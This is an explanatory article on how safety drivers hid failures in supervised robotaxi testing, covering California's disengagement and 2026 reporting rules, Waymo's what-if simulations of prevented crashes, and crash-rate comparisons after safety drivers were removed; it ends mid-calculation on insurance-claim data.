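# What robotaxi service without safety drivers revealed about failures that supervised testing had hidden

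## What does a safety driver change in a robotaxi's test record?

A robotaxi is a taxi that drives itself. Its software uses data from cameras, radar and other sensors to steer, accelerate and brake without help from anyone on board. The system may drive only within its *operating domain*, which is a defined set of places, road types, speeds, hours and weather. Most of the evidence about robotaxis in ordinary American traffic comes from Waymo and Cruise. Waymo belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company. Cruise belonged to General Motors, which has since closed the robotaxi service.

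For years both companies tested with a *safety driver*, a trained person in the driver's seat who watches the automated system and can take over at any moment. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) testing regulation, *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, similarly requires the test driver to monitor the road, supervise the system and be able to take physical control at any time. *Supervised testing* is automated driving on public roads with a safety driver in the vehicle. In *driverless operation*, which Waymo calls rider-only, nobody in the vehicle can take over.

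*Remote assistance* staff advise a driverless car when it meets a situation it cannot manage, for instance by proposing a way around an obstruction, but they do not continuously supervise its driving. The California regulation distinguishes them from remote drivers, who steer and brake a vehicle in real time from a distance. Remote assistance is therefore a poor substitute for a safety driver who is ready to brake. When the system cannot or should not continue its trip, it tries to reach a *minimal risk condition*, a stable stopped state. A safety driver can end that stop as soon as they take the wheel, but a car without one can stay stopped until somebody arrives.

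### Taking the driver out

Waymo began running cars with an empty driver's seat in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, Arizona, in 2017. It opened driverless rides there to the general public in October 2020 and removed the safety drivers from some of its San Francisco cars in March 2022. Cruise began running cars with nobody at the wheel in San Francisco in late 2020 and offering the public driverless rides in early 2022. Both companies kept supervised cars on the road alongside the driverless ones, so the supervised and driverless periods overlap.

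California matters more than its share of the driving would suggest, because it made companies report on their testing. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, set out the three permit stages through which the DMV has regulated the technology:

- testing under the constant supervision of a safety driver in the vehicle;
- testing without a safety driver, with remote staff monitoring the vehicle;
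- commercial operation, which the DMV calls deployment.

A second agency, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), decides whether a company may carry passengers and charge them. It issues its own permits for free "pilot" rides and paid "deployment", with separate versions of each for service with and without a driver. "Deployment" therefore has two meanings in California documents. A company needs the DMV's permit before the CPUC will grant it one.

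Few companies reach the later permit stages. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a legislative hearing, counts 36 companies with a permit to test with a driver, six that have received a permit to test without one, and three that have received a permit to deploy without one. Until 2026, the rules did not require a company to complete a set number of miles at one stage before moving to the next. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the press release on the change, puts the new minimum for ordinary cars at 50,000 miles of testing at each stage.

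### Three things a takeover does to the record

Most obviously, a safety driver prevents crashes by taking over. Suppose a robotaxi is passing a parked delivery van at 25 miles an hour at dusk when a cyclist comes out from behind the van. The car has not begun to slow, so the safety driver brakes. The log records a takeover and no crash, but it doesn't show whether the software would have braked by itself half a second later.

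Statisticians call an observation censored when it ends before the event of interest has happened, as when a patient moves abroad in the middle of a drug trial. A safety driver's takeover similarly hides the *censored outcome*, the result the failure would have had if the driver had not intervened. Waymo later tried to fill in some of these outcomes with *what-if simulation*, a replay that estimates what the automated system would have done without the takeover.

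A safety driver can also take over after something has already gone wrong, so the record doesn't show what the software would have done next. Suppose the robotaxi pulls away from the curb and nudges an empty shopping cart. The safety driver feels the bump, stops the car and gets out to look. The record now shows a trivial *contact event*, meaning any touch between the robotaxi and another object or person, however slight. Without the driver, the software would have had to decide whether it had hit anything, whether to stop where it was or pull over first, and whether it was safe to move at all with a cart wedged under the bumper. Even a thousand such bumps under supervision would teach engineers very little about how the car behaves after contact, though they would learn a good deal about how often it touches things.

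Safety drivers also resolve problems that aren't dangerous. Suppose a truck is double-parked on a narrow street with its hazard lights on, and the robotaxi stops behind it and waits for it to move. After twenty seconds, the safety driver steers around the truck and hands control back. No one was at risk, so a company that reports only takeovers needed for safety can leave this one out, and the public never hears of it. Without the driver, the car would stay stopped in a traffic lane with a bus behind it. The public did come to resent robotaxis stranded like this once companies removed the drivers.

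The test record is missing something different in each scene. For the cyclist, it shows a takeover but not what would have happened without one. For the shopping cart, it includes a crash report that may understate how severe the crash would have been without the safety driver. For the double-parked truck, it may show nothing. I think the last two are harder to correct afterwards, because a what-if simulation needs a logged event to start from and a model of what would have happened next.

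A safety driver can also make the software look worse than it is. If a nervous driver takes over from a car that was coping well, the log records a failure that didn't happen. If the driver stops abruptly without need, the car can be hit from behind in a crash that the software alone would have avoided. But if the driver takes control just before impact, the car is technically in manual mode when it crashes, and a careless count leaves the crash out of the automated total. Chen and Shladover removed manually driven crashes from their San Francisco data but kept those in which the system had disengaged right before the crash, because they considered the automated system responsible for them.

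A safety driver can keep a fault from becoming a crash. In October 2021, a driverless Pony.AI test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign in California. According to the California State Assembly paper, federal investigators found that tiny rounding discrepancies could cause a diagnostic check to report a false location mismatch. The automated system shut itself down, and the car struck the sign within 2.5 seconds. With an alert driver at the wheel, the same fault might have appeared only as one line in an annual report.

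### What the disengagement reports counted

That annual report was California's attempt to record takeovers. Engineers call any switch from automated to manual driving a *disengagement*, but California's reporting rule counted only some of them. Under the wording quoted in the Assembly paper, a disengagement was a deactivation of the autonomous mode because the technology had failed or because safe operation required the test driver to take immediate manual control. For driverless test vehicles, the second condition was instead that the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public required the deactivation. Companies with testing permits reported these events along with their miles.

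A company's takeover rate depends on which takeovers it considers "required". A safety driver who brakes for a cyclist may be acting half a second sooner than necessary. One company counts the takeover because its driver judged it necessary, while another leaves it out because a simulation of the event shows that the car would have stopped in time. Both readings are defensible, but they give different rates for the same driving.

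The California DMV's own descriptions of the rule also differ. Its announcement of the latest annual figures describes a disengagement as the safety driver taking control because of a technology failure "or other concern", which is broader than the quoted definition. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains the 2026 changes, describes the old rule more broadly still, as requiring companies to report any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones. Given these differences, it is unsurprising that companies applied the rule differently. Chen and Shladover conclude that the requirement was too imprecise to produce uniform or comprehensive reporting of the disengagements that mattered for safety. A difference between two companies' disengagement rates therefore partly reflects how each interpreted the rule.

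Disengagement and mileage reports stopped at the commercial stage. The duty to file them came with the testing permits, and California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* defines deployment as operation outside a testing program. When a company moved its cars from a testing permit to a deployment permit, they no longer appeared in the DMV's disengagement and mileage tables.

The DMV continued to receive crash reports at the deployment stage, but the sources disagree about whether companies had to file them. Chen and Shladover write that they still had to, but according to the California State Assembly paper they did not. In either case, the federal *Standing General Order*, in force since 2021, requires companies to report crashes of automated vehicles to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). It does not require them to report miles, which are needed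 to calculate a crash rate. Chen and Shladover got driverless mileage from the quarterly reports that companies had to file with the CPUC.

As the service grew, the disengagement reports came to describe only a minor part of the driving. The reports cover cars with testing permits, which drove a little over 9 million miles in California in the year to November 2025, 4.192 million of them driverless. The Assembly paper puts Waymo's total at 61.5 million miles, though over a longer period, from 2023 to the third quarter of 2025.

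### Why a falling disengagement rate proves little

Even if disengagements were counted perfectly, a falling rate would not show that a car is getting safer, according to Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. They accept that many disengagements are near misses, which help engineers find flaws before anyone gets hurt. In earlier work they fitted statistical growth models to 51 months of Waymo's published disengagements, and they consider such forecasts useful for planning road tests. They object to using the trend as evidence that the car is safe enough.

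Either the vehicle or the safety driver can trigger a takeover. In a passive disengagement, the vehicle detects a fault or a dangerous situation and hands over control. In an active one, the vehicle detects nothing wrong and the driver steps in. Both depend on the driver reacting quickly and correctly. Drivers sometimes intervene unnecessarily because a new traffic pattern makes them uneasy or the ride is uncomfortable. They also sometimes miss dangers that the car has missed, and if nothing happens, no log records the danger.

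A small sum makes the consequence visible. Let $h$ be the number of hazardous failures per 100,000 miles, $q$ the share of them in which the safety driver takes over, and $u$ the number of takeovers that were not needed. The disengagement rate is then

$$d = hq + u$$

In an invented example, a car has 10 hazardous failures in its first year. The driver catches 90% of them and makes 11 needless takeovers, so $d$ is 20. In the second year the car again has 10 hazardous failures, but the driver has come to trust it, catches only 60%, and makes 4 needless takeovers, so $d$ is 10. The published rate has halved although the software has not improved, and the number of failures the driver misses has risen from 1 to 4. Without the driver, all 10 would go uncaught.

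People tend to overlook the drop in $q$. According to Zhao and colleagues, better software probably makes drivers worse supervisors. A driver who has seen little go wrong pays less attention and is slower to believe that the car needs help. How often a driver rescues the car also depends on the mix of failures, which changes with each new version of the software. A driver who reliably corrected a car drifting out of its lane may do much worse with a rare misjudgment that looks normal until the last second. So $h$, $q$ and $u$ all change together, and the public sees only $d$.

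Software updates also complicate prediction. The failure rate can fall over several years even though some releases make the system less reliable. Today's passengers are riding with the latest version, but a trend fitted to earlier versions will not reveal a bad release until a failure occurs much sooner than expected.

A worked example in the same paper, about deaths rather than disengagements, shows how large this effect can be. Suppose one version of a car has driven about 69 million miles without a fatality. Under the paper's assumptions about prior confidence in the design, that is enough to claim with 95% confidence that its fatality rate is below 1.09 per 100 million miles. If the company then releases a new version and an assessor is certain that it is no worse than the old one, all the old miles still count. At 99% certainty, the new version needs around 19 million fatality-free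 miles of its own to support the same claim. At 80%, it needs around 170 million, more than the original version did, because the assessor is relying on a weaker belief about how the versions compare instead of strong evidence about the design. California's 50,000 test miles per phase are an entry requirement and don't provide evidence on this scale.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that better monitoring and log analysis might remove the spurious takeovers from the data and add the missed hazards. They show that an outsider cannot tell from the rate alone why it fell, but they do not show that any particular company's falling rate was misleading.

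$q$ fell to zero in a crash in Tempe, Arizona, on March 18, 2018, when an Uber test car with a safety driver at the wheel struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across the road at night. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates such accidents, found that the automated system had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking while its own system was driving, and relied on the safety driver to intervene, but she was looking at a phone. The Board named the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor oversight of its drivers and its lack of measures against automation complacency among the contributing factors. Supervised testing therefore does not always hide the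 worst outcome. How much it hides depends on how well the safety driver does the job, which disengagement reports did not measure.

### What California requires since 2026

Regulations adopted on April 28, 2026 replace California's disengagement reports with several narrower reports. The California DMV says it made the change because the old reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies had lobbied for the change, complaining of the burden of reporting routine deactivations unrelated to safety.

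The closest successor is a monthly report of *system failures*. A company must report each time a test driver took over in response to a malfunction that prevented the automated system from reliably doing its part of the driving. The California DMV regulation requires the report "irrespective of the results of simulations" predicting how the event would have ended, so a company can no longer leave out a system failure because its simulated replay ended harmlessly. The company still first decides what counts as a "malfunction", which is open to argument if every component works as designed but the car misreads what a cyclist is about to do.

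Companies must report hard braking separately during testing. Braking counts as hard if the vehicle loses at least 3 meters per second of speed while decelerating at more than 5 meters per second squared (about half the force of gravity) for at least half a second. The company must state what object the system identified as the reason for braking, with "no recognized object" among the options. The requirement is an advance because measuring deceleration does not depend on anyone's opinion about safety. But it applies only on roads with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or higher, and Chen and Shladover note that most San Francisco streets have limits of 25 or lower. The braking data will therefore cover little of the driving in San Francisco, which produced much of the early driverless record.

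Mileage reports become monthly, and according to the California State Assembly paper, they now continue after deployment, as do reports of system failures and immobilizations. Only the braking reports end with testing. Crash reports follow the federal format under every permit, and California will still require them if the federal government drops its order. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a law firm's note, points out that the CPUC's separate requirements for robotaxi companies do not change. Apart from the crash reports, the new reporting duties for testing begin 120 days after the regulations take effect, or late August 2026 if the count runs from the day of adoption. Any before-and-after comparison that covers Cruise, or Waymo's first years without drivers, must use the old records.

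The report on *vehicle immobilizations* has no real predecessor. The regulation defines an immobilization as a stop in an active travel lane after which a driverless vehicle cannot continue, so someone has to retrieve it or drive it, in person or remotely. Companies must report where and when it happened, how many minutes the vehicle was stopped, what they tried before a human moved it, and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, sat on rail tracks or had other immobilized cars from the same fleet within 50 meters. According to the Assembly paper, the DMV had previously learned of such stops only from social media and the news.

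The definition of an immobilization seems to exclude a car that stands still for several minutes and then drives on after advice from remote assistance, yet the form lists a remote assistant's command among the ways of clearing the lane. More importantly, the DMV deliberately amended its draft so that the category covers only vehicles in a driverless configuration. If a safety driver steers a stalled test car around the double-parked truck, the company still has no immobilization to report. Unless the company classes the stall as a system failure, the state's files will contain no more about it than they did before.

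## How did Waymo estimate the crashes its safety drivers prevented?

In October 2020, the month it opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix, Waymo released an estimate of the crashes its safety drivers had prevented. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020), written entirely by Waymo employees, lists every contact event the company's cars had been in around Phoenix and adds the contacts that would probably have happened if the safety driver had not taken over. It is the most detailed public attempt to estimate what would have happened in supervised testing without those takeovers.

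Waymo had made a similar estimate when it was still Google's self-driving car project. According to Fortune (2016), Google ran 69 safety-related takeovers through its simulator and concluded that the driver had prevented contact with another object in 13 of them. The software would have been at fault in 10 of the 13, and two involved traffic cones. The 2020 estimate instead starts from every disengagement, the great majority of which were unrelated to safety.

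Nearly all the driving behind the estimate was supervised and took place in 2019. It totaled 6.1 million miles, or more than 500 years of driving for the average licensed American. Waymo left out supervised driving from 2020 because the pandemic had made traffic unrepresentative. The estimate also included 65,000 driverless miles from January 2019 to September 2020. The cars, Chrysler Pacifica minivans, could operate in the East Valley, a group of Phoenix suburbs, on roads with speed limits of up to 45 miles per hour. They could drive at any hour, but not in heavy rain or dust storms.

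### Replaying a takeover

A what-if simulation begins at the moment the safety driver takes over. Waymo feeds the car's logged position, orientation, speed and acceleration, along with its sensor recordings, to the driving software in a simulator. The simulator computes how the car would have moved over the next few seconds if the software had kept control.

Schwall and colleagues based the published figures on the software the car was running at the time of each takeover. A newer version would have given flattering results, because engineers had already used the 2019 takeovers to improve it. This choice makes the estimate fairer, but it means the figures mostly describe the software of 2019, not the version that drove the public without safety drivers in late 2020.

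The simulator then compares the car's simulated path with the recorded positions of other road users. An overlap counts as contact in the replay, but the same situation might not have led to a real crash, because the other road users were reacting to what the safety driver actually did. Schwall and colleagues give the example of a car that begins to slow for a pedestrian standing near a crosswalk. The safety driver can tell that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and resumes the original speed, so the vehicle behind never has to brake. In the replay, the software keeps slowing the car and the recorded vehicle behind hits it, though a real driver would probably have braked.

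Where paths overlap, Waymo therefore replaces the other road user's recorded movement with a model of how a person would have reacted. When something unexpected happens, such as the car ahead braking without warning, the modelled person brakes or swerves after a response time, within human limits. Waymo uses separate models for heavy trucks, pedestrians and cyclists, and for different kinds of surprise. It calibrates them on recordings of real crashes and near-crashes. For the published results, each model always gave the same response to a given situation.

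If the simulated car still touches something, Waymo grades the contact by what the car hit, how fast and at what angle. It uses the *severity classes S0 to S3* of ISO 26262, an international standard for the safety of vehicle electronics, which run from no expected injury (S0) to possibly critical injury (S3). An S1 event carries at least a 10% chance of a minor injury or worse. Schwall and colleagues also split S1 by whether an airbag would go off in any of the vehicles. They assumed that front airbags go off when the crash changes a vehicle's speed by 10 miles per hour or more.

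### Twenty real contacts and 27 prevented ones

More than 99.9% of the disengagements led to no simulated contact. In 27 cases, the simulated car touched another road user. Since those cases were less than 0.1% of the total, there were more than 27,000 disengagements, or at least one every 226 miles on average. VentureBeat, a technology news site, gives Waymo's reported California rate for the period as one per 13,219 miles. The two rates aren't directly comparable because they come from different roads, but much of the gap must come from California's narrower definition of a disengagement.

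The cars were also in 20 real contacts, which together with the 27 simulated ones makes 47 events. Schwall and colleagues report these as 18 actual and 29 simulated outcomes because the safety driver had already taken over before the impact in two of the real collisions. When Waymo simulated those two without the takeover, the collisions came out moderately worse. Schwall and colleagues graded both by the simulated version because they wanted to estimate how the software would have done alone.

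The reclassification is sensible, because counting those two collisions as actual would have credited the software for what the safety driver did to make them less severe. But VentureBeat misread the 29 simulated outcomes as 29 takeovers that had each prevented an accident. A blog post, *New Waymo data shows superhuman safety*, similarly says that 62% of the events did not happen. Two of the 29 did happen, in a milder form, so the right figure is 27 out of 47, or 57%.

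One of the 47 events happened without a safety driver, when another vehicle rear-ended a Waymo car that was slowing down. The other 46 happened under supervision and consist of 19 real contacts and 27 prevented ones. The real contacts alone give a rate of 3.1 contact events of any severity per million miles. Including the prevented ones raises the estimate to 7.5 for the software alone. Someone with only the crash log would have known of 41% of the 46 events.

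The single driverless collision can't confirm or refute that estimate, which would take many more driverless miles to test. At 7.5 contacts per million miles, 65,000 miles would produce about half a contact on average, so one is unsurprising. Waymo also extended the driverless period to the end of September 2020 to include this collision, which raises the apparent rate.

None of the 47 events reached S2 or S3. Simulated outcomes made up 16 of the 30 S0 events, 13 of the 17 S1 events, and 5 of the 8 events severe enough to set off an airbag. The safety drivers seem to have prevented a larger share of the potentially injurious contacts than of the trivial ones, although the numbers are small. Counting only the real contacts would therefore understate both how often the software would have crashed without them and how severe those crashes would have been.

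### A different mix of crashes

Supervision also changed which kinds of crash appeared in the record. The table sorts the 47 events by type. Its last column gives the mix of police-reported crashes among human drivers on urban American roads with speed limits up to 45 miles per hour. Schwall and colleagues took that mix from federal data for 2016 to 2018.

| Type of contact | Actual | Simulated | Airbag-level events | Share of human drivers' crashes |
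|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 | 2 actual | 34% |
| Angled (crossing or turning vehicles) | 1 | 14 | 1 actual, 4 simulated | 27% |
| Sideswipe, same direction | 1 | 9 | none | 11% |
| Head-on, or sideswipe in opposite directions | 0 | 1 | 1 simulated | 5% |
| Reversing | 1 | 1 | none | 1% |
| Pedestrian or cyclist runs into the car | 1 | 2 | none | under 0.5% |
| Car strikes a pedestrian or cyclist | 0 | 0 | none | 2% |
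| Road departure, fixed object or rollover | 0 | 0 | none | 20% |
| Total | 18 | 29 | 3 actual, 5 simulated | 100% |

Rear-end collisions make up 14 of the 18 actual outcomes (78%) but only 16 of all 47 events (34%). Angled collisions rise from 1 of 18 to 15 of 47, and sideswipes from 1 of 18 to 10 of 47. The actual column alone would therefore make being hit from behind by other drivers look like a robotaxi's main problem. The two reclassified collisions make these figures slightly imprecise, but they are too few to change the pattern.

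With the simulated events added, the share of rear-end collisions exactly matches the figure for human drivers. The match is partly a coincidence, because Waymo counted even the lightest contact, while the human figure includes only crashes reported to the police.

The shift probably happened because a safety driver can do little to prevent a rear-end collision. In 15 of the 16, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind, often while it was stopped at a traffic signal. Waymo found the same limit in a separate study that simulated its software in reconstructions of past crashes between human drivers. In every collision the software left unchanged, another vehicle hit the simulated Waymo car from behind.

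Angled collisions and sideswipes usually develop in front of or beside the driver, where an attentive person has a moment to brake or steer. In 11 of the 15 angled events, ten of them simulated, the Waymo car was going straight at or below the speed limit when another vehicle failed to give way. In one simulation, a tractor-trailer ran a stop sign, and the Waymo car braked from 44 to 31 miles per hour before they collided. In another, an oncoming vehicle turned left across the car's path at a signal. The software began braking just before the intersection and slowed the car by 12 miles per hour before impact. Schwall and colleagues rate that collision as the most severe of the 47, close to the boundary between S1 and S2.

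In the other four angled events, the Waymo car was slowing for a right turn with its signal on, where the rightmost lane was about to split in two or had just absorbed another lane. Each time, a passenger vehicle tried to pass it on the right and the safety driver took over. In the replay, the software turned into the passing vehicle's path. Three of the four would have been S1 events. The actual column contains no collision of this kind, so the crash record alone would not have shown that the software had a recurring difficulty with right turns.

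Schwall and colleagues stress that nearly all 47 events involved a traffic violation or other error by somebody else, including all eight at airbag level. The blog post goes further and reports no at-fault events. But fault is irrelevant to counting the crashes that safety drivers prevented. In the 27 prevented contacts, the person in the driver's seat avoided a collision that, according to the simulation, the software would not have avoided. Driverless cars would face other people's mistakes too, because they are part of ordinary traffic.

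That doesn't mean the software is worse than an ordinary driver. Waymo chose its safety drivers for their good driving records, trained them in defensive driving, monitored them for drowsiness and restricted their phone use. They also didn't have to steer or navigate, so they could give their full attention to watching for trouble. Schwall and colleagues expect such people to avoid collisions better than a typical motorist and warn against using these drivers' success to measure human driving in general.

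The last two rows before the total show Waymo's best results. On roads like those in the operating domain, collisions with pedestrians and cyclists, road departures, fixed-object collisions and rollovers account for about 60% of deaths involving human drivers. The Waymo cars had none of these crashes, real or simulated. But Schwall and colleagues describe the overlap test as comparing the car's path with other road users, and they don't explain how a replay would detect a curb or a pole. The zero for fixed objects is therefore more reliable as a record of what happened than as a prediction, and driverless Waymo cars did later hit fixed objects.

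### How the replay can go wrong

Using one fixed reaction for each road user is convenient, but people differ, and the same person differs from one moment to the next. Suppose each takeover $i$ had some probability $p_i$ of ending in contact without the safety driver, given all the ways in which the other road users might have reacted. The expected number of prevented contacts is then

$$E = \sum_i p_i$$

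A model with fixed reactions replaces each $p_i$ with either 0 or 1. In an invented example, each of 100 takeovers gives an attentive driver in the car behind just enough time to brake, but 5% of drivers aren't paying attention. The simulated driver brakes in time in all 100 replays, so the model predicts no contacts, although the expected number is 5. In another 100 takeovers, a typical driver would brake slightly too late, but 40% of drivers would react fast enough to avoid contact. The model predicts 100 contacts, although the expected number is 60.

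Schwall and colleagues acknowledge errors in both directions. Some simulated collisions might not have happened on the road, and some situations that were harmless in the replay might have ended in a crash if another driver had been distracted. They don't estimate which error is larger. The simulations produced 27 prevented contacts, so the count can fall by at most 27, while more than 27,000 takeovers were replayed without contact. Most of those takeovers probably carried no risk, but if even one in a thousand would have led to contact without the safety driver, the number of prevented contacts would double.

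A more complex model could give a range of outcomes instead of a single one. In a companion paper on its safety methods, Waymo (2020) says it uses both kinds. Schwall and colleagues published the single-outcome version "for transparency and simplicity".

The analysts sometimes departed from their usual assumption about how other drivers react. In the simulated head-on collision, a vehicle was coming the wrong way down the Waymo car's lane late at night. The software braked to a complete stop, and the other vehicle hit the stationary car at 29 miles per hour. Schwall and colleagues assumed that the other driver would have done nothing to avoid the crash, because they judged from the circumstances that the driver was badly impaired or fatigued. This assumption is reasonable and makes Waymo's results look worse, but it means that one of the five simulated airbag-level events depends on a guess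 about the other driver's condition.

The simulation of the Waymo car is probably more reliable. Everything in the replay up to the takeover really happened, which is an advantage over an invented scene. Waymo also tests its cars on closed courses to check, for example, that hard braking in the simulator matches real hard braking. But the sensor recordings after the takeover come from the safety driver's path. They fit the simulated car less well as the two paths separate, so the method works much better for the first few seconds after the takeover than for a full minute.

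The replays also stop at the first impact. Schwall and colleagues left out later collisions because it is hard to model how vehicles move after they hit each other, or whether the other driver then brakes or steers. They argue that leaving them out matters little, because 99% of police-reported crashes in the operating domain that began with two vehicles colliding involved no later impact more severe than the first. For fatal crashes, the figure was 95%.

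Those percentages describe human drivers in collisions between vehicles. They don't cover a pedestrian under a car, or what automated software does after its car hits someone. In the October 2023 Cruise crash, the software made its decisive error after the first impact. A replay that ends at contact could not have exposed such an error, however accurate it was.

Even a perfect simulation of these takeovers would have provided little evidence about the rate of severe crashes, because 6.1 million miles is too short a distance. When an event has not occurred in $n$ miles, the upper limit on its rate at 95% confidence is roughly $3/n$. For S2 and S3 events, this limit is about one per 2 million miles. The fatality rate in Zhao and colleagues' worked example was roughly one per 100 million miles, about fifty times lower. Schwall and colleagues say that their mileage supports no meaningful conclusion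 about how often S2 and S3 events occur, but that it is enough to detect moderate to large differences in the rates of S0 and S1 events.

Outsiders cannot rerun the analysis because the models of human reactions are proprietary. VentureBeat complained that without independent vetting, Waymo could underreport or misrepresent its results. It also noted that the company gave no such detail for earlier years or for the other cities where it was testing. Nothing in the paper suggests manipulation, and a company trying to make itself look good would be unlikely to disclose 27 collisions that never took place. Still, unlike a count of real crashes, the estimate depends on trust in Waymo's simulator.

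### What Waymo did with the estimates

Waymo used the replays to help decide whether a car could drive without a safety driver. Its companion paper describes *simulated deployments*, which estimate how the system would perform if it drove alone in a particular operating domain. One form combines supervised driving with what-if simulation. Waymo considers it highly credible because the software being judged controlled the car almost all of the time. The other form reruns old driving logs from start to finish with new software. It is less realistic but much faster, individual engineers can run it themselves, and it doesn't depend on a safety driver having noticed a problem.

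Waymo uses both forms to predict collision rates at each level of severity, then compares those rates with human benchmarks for the same operating domain. It gives the most weight to the most severe events, including those that would injure pedestrians or cyclists. The 2019 data couldn't measure these events, which is largely why Waymo also uses other methods. For example, its collision avoidance tests put the software through thousands of simulated emergencies that call for immediate braking or steering. Waymo built many of them from crash databases and recordings of ordinary driving, and it compares the software's performance with that of a simulated human driver.

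Simulated deployments also track whether the car obeys traffic rules and completes its trips. Trip completion matters because a car that stalls without touching anything would not be counted among the 47 contact events.

Before each major step, Waymo's staff set performance criteria, examine the results of every method and use engineering judgment to decide whether the remaining risk is reasonable, rather than combining the results into a single score. Waymo does its most detailed review before removing the safety driver, then starts with a small driverless operation and expands it gradually. That caution is appropriate given how uncertain the predictions are. But Waymo has not published its thresholds, so nobody outside the company can tell how many simulated collisions would have delayed the launch in Phoenix.

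Waymo still uses what-if simulation when it reviews a new configuration of its system. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve criteria that Waymo reviews before approving one. One criterion, predicted collision risk, combines real collisions with simulated ones from testing and past operations, and compares the resulting rate with a human benchmark. Another covers improper stops and cars that staff have to retrieve. No criterion automatically outranks the others, but a single event can block a deployment and has done so. Waymo can also approve a release with conditions, such as a cap on the fleet's mileage or a slow rollout city by city. The paper does not give the numerical targets.

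Waymo expects the balance of evidence to change as driverless mileage grows. *Interpreting Safety Outcomes* (Favaro, Victor and colleagues, 2023) explains that a company has to rely on supervised driving and simulation before it removes the safety driver, and can rely more on direct observation afterwards. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) likewise describes data from driverless service as the check on the company's predictions. By early 2023, Waymo had enough of that data to publish a record without simulated collisions. Victor, Kusano and colleagues counted 20 actual contact events in the first million driverless miles.

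## Did crashes become more frequent once the safety drivers left?

By the summer of 2023, driverless cars had driven enough in San Francisco for a first comparison with supervised ones. Chen and Shladover of the University of California, Berkeley, calculated reported crashes per mile for driverless and supervised cars in the city, excluding freeways. They used Uber's 2020 trips in San Francisco as the human comparison because Uber had given the CPUC nearly complete figures for that year.

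| Driving in San Francisco | Reported crashes | Million miles | Crashes per million miles | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, human drivers, 2020 | 2,158 | 139.05 | 15.5 | 14.9 to 16.2 |
| Supervised cars, all companies, 2020–2022 | 145 | 9.21 | 15.7 | 13.3 to 18.5 |
| Waymo driverless, free rides, 2022–2023 | 14 | 0.99 | 14.1 | 7.7 to 23.6 |
| Cruise driverless, free rides, 2022–2023 | 27 | 0.46 | 58.6 | 38.6 to 85.2 |
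| Cruise driverless, paid rides, 2022–2023 | 17 | 0.27 | 63.9 | 37.2 to 102.3 |

Chen and Shladover give no intervals. Those in the last column are calculated from the counts, assuming that crashes happen independently and at a steady rate. The number of crashes over a fixed distance then has a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of the expected number. With 14 crashes expected, the standard deviation is 3.7, so Waymo could easily have had 10 or 18 crashes without any change in how its cars drove.

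On these figures, Waymo's driverless cars crashed 11% less often per mile than the supervised cars. But the interval for that ratio runs from about 0.5 to 1.5, so the data don't rule out a rise of a third. Cruise's paid and free rides together had 44 crashes in 0.73 million miles, or 3.8 times the supervised rate. The interval for that ratio runs from 2.7 to 5.4, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

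Injury crashes were too rare to show whether their rate changed once the safety drivers left. The supervised cars had 23 crashes with a reported injury, or 2.5 per million miles, and Waymo's driverless cars had none. At the supervised rate, the driverless cars would be expected to have two or three, with about an 8% chance of having none.

The supervised figure pools Waymo, Cruise, Zoox and Lyft, so it isn't a true "before" for either Waymo or Cruise. The four companies' systems were at different stages of development, so Waymo's own supervised rate may have been well below 15.7 and Cruise's well above it. The supervised period also begins earlier and includes months of 2020 when the pandemic nearly stopped testing. The driverless cars drove more at night, when they met fewer other road users, and companies presumably remove the driver first from their most mature software. These last two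 differences favor the driverless cars, so they could hide a real increase at Waymo and make Cruise's higher rate harder to dismiss.

Cruise's mileage is doubtful, though. The CPUC figures show only 0.73 million driverless miles, but Cruise had already published a safety comparison covering its first million before Chen and Shladover submitted their paper in August 2023. If the CPUC's reports left out some of the miles on which the crashes happened, the true rate was lower than 60 per million.

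Cruise's comparison also used a very different human benchmark, meaning the crash rate of human drivers on comparable roads, adjusted for differences in reporting. Researchers at the University of Michigan and Virginia Tech estimated that ride-hail cars in San Francisco crashed once every 15,414 miles, or 64.9 times per million miles, four times the rate Uber reported. Cruise claimed 65% fewer collisions than that, which implies about 23 per million miles. Chen and Shladover suspect that the benchmark counted some crashes twice because the two research teams' records didn't match exactly. But Uber's figure is probably too low because drivers don't report every scrape. Cruise's driverless cars probably crashed more often than its supervised cars, but how much more often depends heavily on whose count is right.

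### One company with and without its safety drivers

Insurance claims allow a better comparison because the data separate one company's miles by who was driving. *Comparative Safety Performance of Autonomous- and Human Drivers* (Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues, 2023) is a joint study by Waymo and Swiss Re, a company that insures other insurers. It counts third-party liability claims, in which people seek compensation from whoever they hold responsible for damage or injury, and uses human-driven private cars insured in the same ZIP codes as a baseline. Carrier Management (2023), an insurance trade journal, breaks the results down by driving mode.

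| Who was driving | Million miles | Property-damage claims per million miles | Bodily-injury claims against the human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's trained staff, by hand | 14.4 | 2.22 (human baseline 3.34) | 45% lower |
| Software with a safety driver | 35.2 | about 0.17 (reconstructed below) | 92% lower |
| Software alone | 3.9 | 0.78 (human baseline 3.26) | no claims |

Carrier Management gives the property-damage result for supervised driving only in combination with driverless driving, as 93% below the human baseline. That is enough for a rough reconstruction. The driverless miles produced

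$$0.78 \times 3.87 \approx 3 \text{ claims}$$

and, with a human baseline of about 3.3 per million miles, the combined 39.1 million miles produced

$$(1 - 0.93) \times 3.3 \times 39.1 \approx 9 \text{ claims}$$

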